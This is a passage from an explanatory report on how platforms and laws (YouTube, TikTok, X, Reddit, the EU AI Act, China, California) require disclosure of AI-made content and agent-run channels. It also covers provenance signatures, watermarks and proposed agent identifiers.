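If Lost Harbours invented a mutiny and illustrated it with a real photograph of the wreck, the operator could probably answer "no" to YouTube's question about AI use, but an accurate AI reconstruction of the ship sinking would need a label. Viewers can therefore learn something about the pictures from the label, but very little about whether to believe the story. Under the same exception, even an honest operator would not have had to declare the apparently AI-written scripts that paid actors read in political videos.

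There is a good argument for exempting scripts from labelling, because viewers would soon ignore a label that appeared whenever somebody had asked a chatbot to tidy up an outline. But the exemption also covers an agent that writes a hundred scripts a day without anyone reading them.

In May 2026, YouTube made its labels for realistic AI content easier to see. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), they appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. Animated or obviously unreal AI content gets a notice only in the expanded description. YouTube also began adding labels itself when a creator does not say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant realistic AI use.

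YouTube says that a label alone won't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. Creators who repeatedly omit required labels may have their videos removed or be suspended from the revenue-sharing programme. An operator who labels honestly therefore has little to lose from YouTube, but viewers who dislike AI may click away and reduce the watch time that the agent is trying to increase.

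### TikTok, Meta and the music services

TikTok requires a clear label on realistic depictions of people or scenes made with AI or ordinary editing. *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, by the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, quotes this rule from guidelines dated 24 September 2026. TikTok also bans AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, so a fabricated naval battle would break the rules even if it were labelled.

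TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) explains that the platform's labels show whether the creator, TikTok's detection system or one of TikTok's own AI tools identified the content as AI-made. This is useful because a creator's admission is much stronger evidence than a detector's guess. TikTok also announced a test of a setting that lets people see less AI content in their feeds.

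TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026, according to a statement published by C2PA, an industry group that TikTok had joined. If both totals count the same things, TikTok was adding more than 7 million labels a day. Neither total measures what share of TikTok's AI content has a label.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required people since 2024 to label realistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally. Like YouTube and TikTok, it also adds labels when it detects signs of AI in a file.

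The music service Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026, while Spotify, YouTube Music and SoundCloud rely on uploaders to disclose it. Indicator (2026) compared seven services and found little sign of enforcement at any of them. On Bandcamp, the profile of a power metal project named Valkyrae credited the music to Suno, an AI music generator, so a text search for "Suno" would have found it. Indicator flagged the profile five times, but Bandcamp removed it only after Indicator asked for comment.

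### Signed records and hidden watermarks

A file can hold evidence of how it was made, so platforms don't have to rely entirely on what creators tell them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for provenance data called Content Credentials. When an image generator that supports the standard makes a picture for Lost Harbours, it attaches a statement identifying the tool and the use of AI. It also computes a *hash*, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. The generator then signs the statement and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.

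A platform that receives the picture computes the hash again and checks the signature against the signer's public certificate. If both match, they confirm who signed the statement and that nobody has changed the picture since. They don't show whether the picture fairly illustrates the story, because a genuine photograph of a different wreck could also pass both checks.

A *watermark* is a faint pattern that a generator adds to the pixels or sound. People don't notice it, but a detector built for it can find it. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, while any attached statement is lost. Heavy cropping or distortion can still make the watermark unreadable. Many companies use both watermarks and attached statements. For example, Google's remixing tool Gemini Omni adds C2PA data and Google's own watermark, SynthID, according to PPC Land.

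Watermarking and signing both depend on the cooperation of whoever generates the content. An operator who runs an open-weight model can usually turn off its watermark and leave the output unsigned.

### Where the evidence disappears

Even when a generator signs its pictures, the signature may be lost before upload. If the Lost Harbours agent combines twelve signed pictures with a synthetic voice and captions, editing software that supports C2PA can list the pictures as ingredients and sign the finished video, but other software writes a new file with no credentials. In that case, YouTube has to rely on the operator's answer, its own detector or any watermark it can read.

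More evidence that a video is AI-made disappears when somebody copies it to another platform. TikTok acknowledges that people can lose or remove labels when they edit or re-upload a file, so it adds an invisible watermark to content made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with C2PA credentials. But if an upload lost its credentials during editing, they can't trigger the watermark.

TikTok is also the only company that can read its watermark. Since November 2026, it has let anyone use a public page to check a file, even without a TikTok account (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). The tool looks only for signs of TikTok's own AI features, so it would correctly return a negative result for a Lost Harbours video made with another company's model. That result wouldn't show whether the video was AI-made, but many people would probably take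 it as proof that the video was real.

YouTube's rules give operators who want to avoid an AI label a reason to remove C2PA metadata from their videos. A creator can't change a label that YouTube applied because of this metadata, but can usually remove one that rests only on YouTube's detector by answering "no" to the question about AI use. Running a video through an ordinary converter may be enough to strip the metadata. YouTube could ask for evidence before removing a detector's label, but this would inconvenience people whose real footage the detector had misjudged.

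None of these records would show that an agent runs a channel. They describe files, so even a complete set of credentials for a Lost Harbours video could omit that no person chose the subject or approved the upload.

### What a missing label means

Platforms fail to label much of the AI-made content they host. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted roughly 500 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. YouTube changed its detection in May 2026, after the audit, so it may label more now.

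If a platform labels only 30% of AI-made videos, viewers can infer very little from the absence of a label. Suppose a feed has 1,000 videos and 200 are AI-made, about the share that Kapwing found in a new YouTube user's feed. If the platform never labels a human-made video by mistake, 60 videos get a label. The other 940 include 140 AI-made videos, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made is about 15%, compared with 20% for the feed as a whole.

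Viewers who recognise unlabelled AI content can report it, but Indicator found that none of the music services offered AI as a reason in their reporting forms. People had to choose another reason, such as copyright infringement, or explain the problem in a notes field. Adding the option would take little work, although some users would use it against musicians they disliked.

### What labels do to belief

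The effect of an AI label depends on what people think it means. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

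Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole piece without human supervision. That assumption would be roughly right for Beatline Sports but unfair to Ukraine's Channel 24, whose editors check every AI-made item. A label that doesn't mention human review therefore puts careful operators at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to avoid the label or stop paying for review.

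Labels seem to have much less effect on political arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some readers that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift, readers' judgements of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it. About 95% of the readers given a label believed it, so they hadn't ignored the labels.

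Both results can be right. Readers can't check a headline on the spot, so its source is one of the few clues they have, but they can judge an argument on its merits, or at least feel able to. If this explains the difference, a label would make people somewhat warier of a claim that Walmart is closing hundreds of stores, but would do little to weaken a commentator's case against the mayor of New York.

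In these survey experiments, people had time to read the label and knew they were being asked for their opinion. Someone scrolling through Shorts may not notice a label at all. The experiments also labelled single items. A label on an account might have a larger effect because followers would see it repeatedly, or a smaller one because they would get used to it.

### Account labels on X and Reddit

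X allows automated accounts, but its developer guidelines require them to have an "Automated" label on the profile, a biography identifying the account as a bot and naming its operator, and a link to an account managed by a person. X's *Developer Policy* adds that operators must never confuse people about whether an account is a bot. A person who sees a false post from a compliant bot therefore knows whom to complain to, information that no content label provides.

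X also restricts what automated accounts can do, even when they are correctly labelled. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automated posts about trending topics and substantially similar posts across several accounts. An agent that looks for rising subjects and posts about them on X could break the first rule every day. An AI bot also needs X's written approval before it replies to people, and may then reply only once to each interaction. The Andon FM agents answered listeners on X, so a radio station that did the same would need that approval.

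In February 2026, X also warned that accounts with no human tapping the screen risked suspension. Its April rules still allow automated posts of weather data and news feeds, so the warning was probably aimed only at software that operates the website or app the way a person would. X bans such software and may permanently suspend accounts that use it, but it would allow a bot to publish the same posts through its official programming interface.

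This distinction makes sense for X, which can limit or withdraw access to its interface and has a record of who registered. It makes less sense to followers, who can't see how a post was submitted. It also means that an honest operator whose agent works through a browser can't make the account legitimate by labelling it.

Reddit takes a simpler approach. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an [App] label for automated accounts that follow the rules. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the labels were due to move to account profiles on 31 March, with "Developer Platform App" for programs built on Reddit's own system and "App" for other automated accounts. Developers who register give Reddit a way to contact them, but the label doesn't name them. X's rule is better in this respect, because a reader who finds an error in an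 automated Reddit post can tell from the label only that a machine posted it.

Bots that Reddit detects without the label face restrictions and possible bans, according to Social Media Today, which connects the policy to an experiment by University of Zurich researchers. The researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to change Reddit users' minds on divisive subjects, and many users were angry when they found out. Reddit may now ask the owner of a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it. In his announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Huffman stresses that Reddit doesn't want to know who that person is.

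Reddit's label describes how an account operates, so it doesn't reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. As PPC Land (2026) explains, a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive chores could receive the label. Someone who pastes a chatbot's comments into an ordinary account all day would not, because Reddit has no sitewide rule on AI-written text. Huffman called such writing annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate. Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use, which would keep the label off the moderator's personal account but would not help readers identify pasted chatbot text.

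### Banning automated accounts

On 10 March 2026 Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform also known as RedNote, announced action against what it calls AI hosting, in which software generates and publishes posts and writes comments, private messages and group chats. *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (Li, 2026) reports that the platform will ban accounts registered and operated through such tools, and accounts whose public posts come entirely from them. Accounts that use them occasionally will receive warnings or reduced distribution, depending on how serious the use is.

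Li mentions no exemption for accounts that disclose the software. If there is none, honest operators have good reason to leave the platform or hide the software, and the platform loses the information a label would have provided. The ban could also remove harmless accounts, such as one that posts tide times.

The ban is easier to justify on Xiaohongshu than it would be on YouTube, though. Posts there are supposed to reflect people's own experiences, and an agent that recommends a restaurant hasn't eaten there. A label would disclose that an agent wrote the recommendation but wouldn't make it more useful. A history channel's video about a shipwreck needs to be accurate, and software can get the facts right.

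TikTok is trying a narrower approach. It announced a test of detection for accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026). This would concentrate on subjects where false information can do the most damage and leave alone, for example, an automated channel about tide times.

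### A label for an agent-run channel

A proper label for Lost Harbours would have to combine parts of these schemes and add some information that none of them requires. It could read:

> Software chooses the subjects, makes the videos and publishes them. A person checks videos about crimes, recent deaths or living people. Last month, that was 9 of 60 videos. The software's goal is to increase watch time. Lost Harbours Ltd runs this channel. You can report an error here.

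A shorter version, "Run by software for Lost Harbours Ltd", could appear beside the channel's name on every video and link to the full text. A podcast would need a spoken version at the start of each episode, like the one Inception Point AI's hosts eventually used, because people often listen without looking at a screen.

The label lists decisions because "made with AI" leads people to assume that software did everything. Viewers can use the review figures to judge how much checking took place. A platform can also compare the monthly total with its own upload records, which makes an exaggerated claim easier to disprove. The label includes the operator's name, following X's rule.

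The agent's goal is the most debatable part of the label, since newspapers don't print their sales targets and human YouTubers don't have to disclose that they want views. But an agent follows a written instruction that the operator can copy into the label, and viewers can't learn it any other way. Disclosing the goal may not change what many people watch, but it would help journalists and researchers compare channels with different goals.

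Some channels don't fit the usual categories. The table shows how YouTube's current content rule and the draft label would apply to three of them. The last row depends on Tani being right about how the paid actors' channels worked.

| Channel | AI label required on YouTube? | Main text of the draft label |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's medical history channel | Yes, for realistic AI scenes | Software suggests subjects and makes the videos. A person approves every idea and video, about nine a week. |
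| A retired lecturer's clips, chosen by an agent | No | The recordings are genuine. Software chooses, cuts and publishes the clips to increase watch time. |
| Political commentary by paid actors | No, if the footage is real | Actors read scripts written with AI. Staff choose the subjects using audience figures. |

Wu's channel is the easiest to describe. An "Automated" label would suggest that nobody was in charge, although Wu reviews every video. The weekly number matters because an operator who clicked "approve" on 200 videos a day could also claim that a person approved each one. Viewers who saw the number could estimate how closely anybody had watched.

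The lecture channel shows a weakness in the draft. An agent could end a clip after the speaker explains a theory but before he rejects it. Calling the recording genuine, though accurate, might then make the clip more misleading. Each clip should therefore link to the full recording and give the time at which the passage begins. The agent could still choose misleading passages, but a doubtful viewer could check them within a minute.

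For the paid actors, the operator's name would be the most useful line on the label. If every channel had named the same company, any viewer who followed two of them could have noticed the connection. But that company would have had the strongest reason to enter a different name on each channel, so the label would work only if YouTube checked the name before displaying it.

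## What the law requires to be disclosed

Several laws now require parts of that label. Suppose the small company in Ireland that operates Lost Harbours starts a second channel called Harbour News. An agent picks the stories, writes the scripts and publishes 40 videos a day on YouTube, and nobody checks them first. A realistic synthetic presenter named Nora reads the news. The agent also posts each script as an article on the channel's website and replies to viewers' comments. The channel has viewers across the EU, in California and in Australia, and the operator uploads copies to a Chinese video platform.

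### Labels for a synthetic presenter in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers more of what Harbour News does than any other law. It divides transparency duties between the *provider*, who develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. For Harbour News, the providers are the companies behind the agent software, the voice generator and the video model, and the deployer is the operator. YouTube is neither when it only hosts the videos.

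The operator is responsible even when the agent makes the decisions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the deployer is whoever decides what the system is for and how to use it, with or without technical control over it. The duties also apply to anyone outside the EU who expects the output to reach people there. Purely personal use is exempt, but a channel with regular income doesn't count as personal.

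A deployer must disclose *deep fakes*, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and it lists realistic AI personas among its examples. Nora would therefore be covered, even though she resembles nobody in particular. This interpretation is sensible, since viewers who take Nora for a journalist are misled whether or not she looks like a real person. But it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing", and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

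The transparency duties began on 2 August, but in July the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

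Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, so hidden data in the video file isn't enough. The label has to appear by the time a viewer first sees the content, and a notice in the terms of use doesn't count. If people are likely to join partway through, as they would on a radio station, the operator should repeat the label. The European Commission lets operators rely on a platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear enough, so YouTube's label for realistic AI content could meet the requirement for Nora.

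Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a more discreet notice that doesn't spoil them, but news can't. When a video is both informative and creative, the stricter rule applies, so Harbour News would still need a prominent label if it gave Nora a few jokes.

### The exemption for edited text

A separate rule covers the website articles. A deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered a published text if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts politics, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development worth public debate as matters of public interest, so the rule would cover nearly everything on Harbour News.

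The text needs no label if it has passed human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. An editor must have the power to change or reject the article. A spelling check, a quick approval or an editorial policy that nobody applies doesn't count, and neither does a check by another AI system. The text loses the exemption if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

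A fully automated channel therefore can't use the exemption, however accurate its articles are. Even if Harbour News added three more models to check every date and quotation, its articles would still need labels. If a person reviewed a random sample of 300 of a week's 3,000 articles, only those 300 could go without a label.

The operator could hire an editor. If checking an article takes 15 minutes, 40 articles a day would take ten hours. At $20 an hour, that is $5 per article, while a label costs almost nothing. The exemption also covers only text, so even if a person checked every word of Nora's script, the operator would still have to label the video to disclose that she is synthetic.

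The EU rule lets publishers leave the label off AI-written news that they have reviewed. This exemption makes labels fairer to careful publishers, because readers tend to assume that nobody supervised an AI-labelled article, as Altay and Gilardi found. Under the rule, that assumption should be right more often. But an authority would need figures on staff and output to tell a careful review from a cursory one.

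The rule also seems to miss AI-written scripts that people read aloud. The European Commission treats text as published when a large number of potential readers can access it, so a script that viewers only hear is probably not published text, though captions or a transcript might bring it within the rule. The paid actors who read apparently AI-written political commentary are real people, so their appearance doesn't make the videos deep fakes.

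A publisher that claims the exemption should make the responsible person, company or office easy to find, with contact details. Another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, lets media companies declare to very large platforms that they meet certain standards, including human review of AI content, and in return gives them some protection against sudden removal. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* argues that a media company making this declaration is in effect also claiming the AI Act exemption. The law firm adds that it is unclear what standard of review is sufficient. If platforms accepted these declarations without checking them, an automated network could gain protection meant for newsrooms.

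### When the agent answers a comment

Article 50 also requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The Act doesn't mention agents, as the law firm William Fry points out, but the European Commission's guidelines do. Under these, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If its provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it should identify itself whenever an interaction is reasonably likely.

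This duty is the closest EU law comes to an account label that names the operator, but it applies only when the agent converses with someone. Harbour News's agent should say that it is software acting for the Irish company when it answers a comment. The duty doesn't arise if the agent only publishes videos, so an operator could avoid giving a name by turning off replies. Andon FM's agents took phone calls, so the duty would have applied if listeners in the EU had called after 2 August.

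The provider is responsible for this disclosure. A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider, so the Irish company might have both sets of duties. The duty still applies if the agent is released as free, open-source software, but a supplier of only a component, such as a code library, is exempt. The requirement to name the operator is more open to challenge than the requirement to disclose the AI, because the Act itself only requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI system.

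### Marking, signatures and fines

Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. The amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) delayed only this duty, giving providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December that year to comply. The labelling duties on operators began on time.

The deep-fake rule exempts some older material. If Harbour News had generated a video of Nora in July and published it in September, the video wouldn't have needed a label. The accompanying article would have needed one, because the rule for text depends on the date of publication. The European Commission encourages people to label old deep fakes anyway, but doesn't expect them to search their archives.

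The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* offers providers and deployers an easier way to prove that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. One section covers marking by providers, and another covers labelling by deployers, who can use icons supplied by the EU. Providers and deployers who don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

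By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the voluntary code, 103 as providers and 219 as deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include ElevenLabs, whose voices narrate Adavia Davis's history videos, or InVideo, whose logo appeared on many of the videos about invented naval clashes. Both may comply in other ways. The deployers include several Greek and Lithuanian news sites but none of the commercial networks described earlier, which is unsurprising because a voluntary code mostly attracts companies that want to be seen complying.

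The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is *lower*. If Harbour News's operator had annual revenue of €200,000, a single fine could not exceed €6,000. Davis's channels, at about $700,000 a year, would face a maximum of about $21,000. An operator who expected an honest label to reduce income by more than 3% might prefer to risk a fine. Repeated fines or an order to correct the videos would change that calculation.

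Ireland's national authority would normally supervise Harbour News, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to that authority. The EU's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for the providers of certain systems, including those built into very large platforms, so it would supervise the provider of a video generator built into YouTube but not an independent channel that used the generator.

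The European Commission has published a running count of signatures, but its pages on the code and guidelines list no fines or investigations. Four months in, it is too soon to tell much about how strict enforcement will be. Authorities would also have to identify small operators who hide their names, which reporters often couldn't do even with months to investigate.

### Whether YouTube must act against automated networks

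Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections, public debate or public health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be billions for Google.

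Article 35 suggests several measures, including prominent marking of realistic but false images, audio and video. The European Commission notes that this goes beyond the AI Act's deep-fake rule because it includes fakes made with ordinary editing software. Marking is only one of the options, so a platform that labels too little hasn't automatically broken the law.

Neylan and colleagues argue that YouTube has probably broken the law. The channels in their study posted near-copies of the same stories with small changes in wording and pictures. They say this can evade duplicate detection and lead the recommendation system to treat one operator's message as if it came from many independent sources. They also say YouTube should have expected this tactic, since researchers had already documented similar methods in Shadow Play, a pro-China operation that YouTube took down in 2023 and 2024. They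 think removing accounts one by one is not enough, because AI can create replacement channels almost instantly. They want YouTube to look for videos with the same meaning and for accounts that coordinate their posting.

The foreseeability argument is convincing, because a YouTube risk assessment that ignored automated networks after Shadow Play would be hard to defend. In the Canadian group of channels, some videos had hundreds of thousands of views and one approached a million, so the problem wasn't limited to unwatched uploads. But the channels in the other group usually had between 1,000 and 4,000 subscribers, and a few thousand videos are a tiny part of YouTube. The channels' survival shows that YouTube's measures missed some networks, but it doesn't show how many others YouTube stopped.

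The study doesn't examine YouTube's risk assessments or detection systems. Four of the channels had become inaccessible by April 2026, but the study doesn't establish why. The operators' motives are unknown, and the researchers found no conclusive link to a state. A network run for money could still create a systemic risk, but without a clear effect on an election or public debate, it is harder to argue that the risk was serious enough to require stronger measures.

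YouTube could add that the DSA forbids any general obligation to monitor everything users post, and that Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. Software that removed similar videos could also remove honest channels' reports on the same press release. That risk is a good reason to test such software carefully, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Platforms must publish summaries of their risk assessments and independent audits, and regulators can demand internal data. The case against YouTube would be stronger with evidence that it knew about a particular network, had an easy way to limit it and kept recommending its videos.

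In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, over misleading paid verification ticks, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The ticks are relevant here because X had presented accounts as verified without meaningfully checking who ran them. The decision doesn't settle whether leaving automated networks online breaches Article 35.

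### China, Australia and California

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, assign duties to three parties. The service that generates the content must add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people, and embed hidden data in the file to identify the service. The platform must check uploads for that data. The person who uploads the content must declare that AI made it. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels.

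When Harbour News uploads a copy of Nora's video to a Chinese platform, its operator must therefore declare that the video is AI-generated. If the platform finds the hidden data, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds only the operator's declaration, it says the video may be AI-generated. If it finds neither but detects other signs, it marks the video as suspected AI content. Three labels give viewers a better idea of the evidence than one would.

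The measures also cover text and have no equivalent of the EU's editorial exemption. An AI-written article that an editor had checked line by line could go unlabelled in the EU but would need a declaration on a Chinese platform. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other Chinese laws.

Australia regulates a much smaller part of the problem. Its Commercial Radio Code of Practice 2026, in force since 1 July, requires stations to disclose when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or the news. Shimabukuro reports that the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) said listeners wanted more transparency about AI. The code binds licensed commercial broadcasters, so it wouldn't apply to Harbour News on YouTube or to an internet station such as Andon FM. If a commercial station in Sydney broadcast Nora's bulletin every morning, it would have to disclose the synthetic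 voice, but not whether a person or an agent had chosen the stories.

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, defines a bot as an automated account on which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" don't result from a person. Harbour News fits that definition well, but the law forbids only using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A news channel that earns money from adverts isn't necessarily doing either. If the agent began urging viewers to vote for a candidate while posing as a human journalist, the law could apply, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody meant to deceive. An operator who had only told the agent to increase watch time could plausibly deny that intent.

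California's AI Transparency Act covers content rather than accounts. As amended in 2025, it has applied since 2 August 2026 to developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden information about each file's origin, give users the option of adding a visible label and provide a free detection tool. From 2027, large platforms must let users see the provenance data in files. These rules do not require the operator of Harbour News to turn on the visible label.

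### What triggers each duty

The table shows which feature of a channel brings each law into play.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, labelling | Operator | Deep fakes; unreviewed AI text of public interest | €15 million or 3% of turnover; the lower for small firms |
| EU AI Act, interaction | Agent's developer | Conversation with a person | Same |
| EU AI Act, marking | Developer of the generator | Synthetic output | Same |
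| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platform | Systemic risk | 6% of turnover |
| China's labelling measures | Generator, platform and uploader | AI-made content, including text | Set by other laws |
| Australia's radio code | Commercial station | Synthetic host of a regular programme or news | No fixed fine; ACMA can add licence conditions |
| California's bot law | Person using the bot | Automated account that deceives people to sell or win votes | None of its own; prosecutors can use unfair-competition law |
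| California's AI Transparency Act | Large developers; platforms from 2027 | AI-made images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation per day |

Most of these duties depend on how the content was made, but California's bot law covers automated accounts and the EU's interaction rule covers automated conversations. None of the laws requires a channel to disclose that software chooses its subjects. The retired lecturer's channel uses genuine recordings, so it could operate without a label under all of these laws, as long as the agent didn't talk to viewers or publish long texts.

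EU media law comes closest to addressing who chooses the stories. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection of programmes and their organisation. If nobody at Harbour News picks or approves the stories, the company would have difficulty claiming that control. It could argue that it chose the agent's goal and can switch the agent off, much as a newspaper's owner appoints an editor. But an owner can ask an editor to justify a front page, while an operator who never looks at the output may not know what the channel published. Failing this test would only deny Harbour News some legal advantages, not require it to tell viewers that software picks the news.

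Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a notice whenever nobody approves individual items before publication. They would have to decide whether the rule applies to a newspaper website that uses software to order its home page, or a radio station that picks songs automatically. The rule could sensibly cover only channels where software both selects the subjects and publishes the items. That would include the lecture channel but not the newspaper, whose journalists still decide what to write.

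### Free speech and anonymity

Some people have good reasons to hide behind a synthetic presenter. In 2024, Venezuelan journalists used two AI-generated newsreaders so that the government couldn't identify and arrest the people who made their reports. A law that required every channel to publish its operator's name would have put them in danger.

The EU's deep-fake rule mostly lets publishers stay anonymous, because they can label a presenter as synthetic without saying who made her. The Venezuelan journalists told their audience that the newsreaders were AI. The editorial exemption is more demanding, but a publisher can give an office's contact details instead of a person's name, or keep the AI label and not claim the exemption. Under the guidelines, however, an agent that talks to viewers must say whom it acts for, so a dissident group would be safer if it turned off automated replies.

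Hidden data can also threaten anonymity. China's measures require each file to contain a content number and the name or code of the service that generated it. A service that supplies unlabelled output at a user's request must also keep records about that user for at least six months. Those records could help trace the source of a fraud or identify a critic of the government. A mark only needs to show that AI made a file, so lawmakers can require marking without requiring a link to a person.

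The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to disclosure requirements in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that Ohio couldn't punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. An operator could use that ruling to challenge a law that required political channels to name their owners. The ruling would be less useful against a law that required only a notice saying "software selects and publishes these videos", though a court might still ask why the government should compel even a true statement. California's bot law is easier to defend because it covers only deception about sales and votes, but that limit also means it covers few news channels.

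Labelling requirements for automated accounts can also burden people who write their own posts. If a platform suspects that a prolific commentator is a bot, the commentator may have to prove otherwise, and the easiest proof is often an identity document. Narrower duties reduce this risk. For example, an authority could ask a channel that publishes 40 videos a day who approved them, without requiring anything from individuals who post many comments.

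## Tying an agent to a responsible person

An authority can ask who approved a channel's videos only if it knows who runs the channel. Reporters never found the operators of several of the networks described earlier, and a channel can run under an invented name. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed that an agent acting online present an *agent identifier*, a verifiable credential that shows which agent is acting and who answers for it.

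### Four questions about an upload

When a video arrives from Lost Harbours, YouTube might want to know whether software sent it, which agent it was, who authorised the agent to publish on the channel, and who is responsible for the video if it defames somebody. The last two can be different parties. A freelancer might set up the agent and sign the authorisation, while Lost Harbours Ltd collects the income and is the company that the defamed person would sue.

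Most schemes answer only some of these questions. A verified company account establishes who is responsible, but not whether a person or a program published a given post. The model's name doesn't identify the agent, since thousands of unrelated channels could use the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash of the model's trained weights as a partial identifier, because every agent running the same release has the same hash.

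### IDs issued by the company that runs the model

An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), described identifiers that would link an action to an agent, its user and the companies behind it, with an "agent card" attached for further details. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in more detail. Their ID contains a unique string for one *instance* of a system, which is roughly one chat session. It also contains or links to information such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to find that aircraft's history.

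The company that hosts the model would issue the ID and send it whenever the agent contacts another service. The service then has to check that nobody has altered the ID on the way, forged one in the company's name, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. To stop someone from using a genuine ID with another agent, the company has to bind the ID to a particular output, much as Content Credentials bind a statement to a picture.

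A channel agent fits this definition awkwardly, because it may start a new session every morning and rely on its memory file for everything that happened earlier. If each session had a new ID, YouTube couldn't connect a false story the agent posted on Tuesday with one it posted on Monday. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, and the same rule would make sense for an agent that resumes from its notes.

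The links between related agents could be more valuable. If one of Wu's agents created a separate agent for each translation, a platform that found an error in the Portuguese version could trace the other versions through their agents' IDs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could break those links by copying text into a new session by hand.

Under this scheme, a platform stops an agent by blocking its ID and reporting it to the hosting company, which can shut the agent down. This is useful when the operator isn't watching. But a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the information in the ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the original documentation, so a properly signed ID could have linked to an out-of-date description.

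### Permission from the operator

An ID from the model's host doesn't show that Lost Harbours Ltd allowed the agent to publish. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing this by extending two standards that most internet users already rely on. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another without handing over a password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, and companies use it for buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

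The scheme uses three signed pieces of data, called tokens. An identity provider issues the user's *ID token*, as in an ordinary login. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and an *agent-ID token* carries the agent's unique identifier and any details about its abilities and limits. The user then signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two so that nobody can move it to another agent unnoticed. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. It can also include an address for logs. The service checks all three tokens before it lets the agent act.

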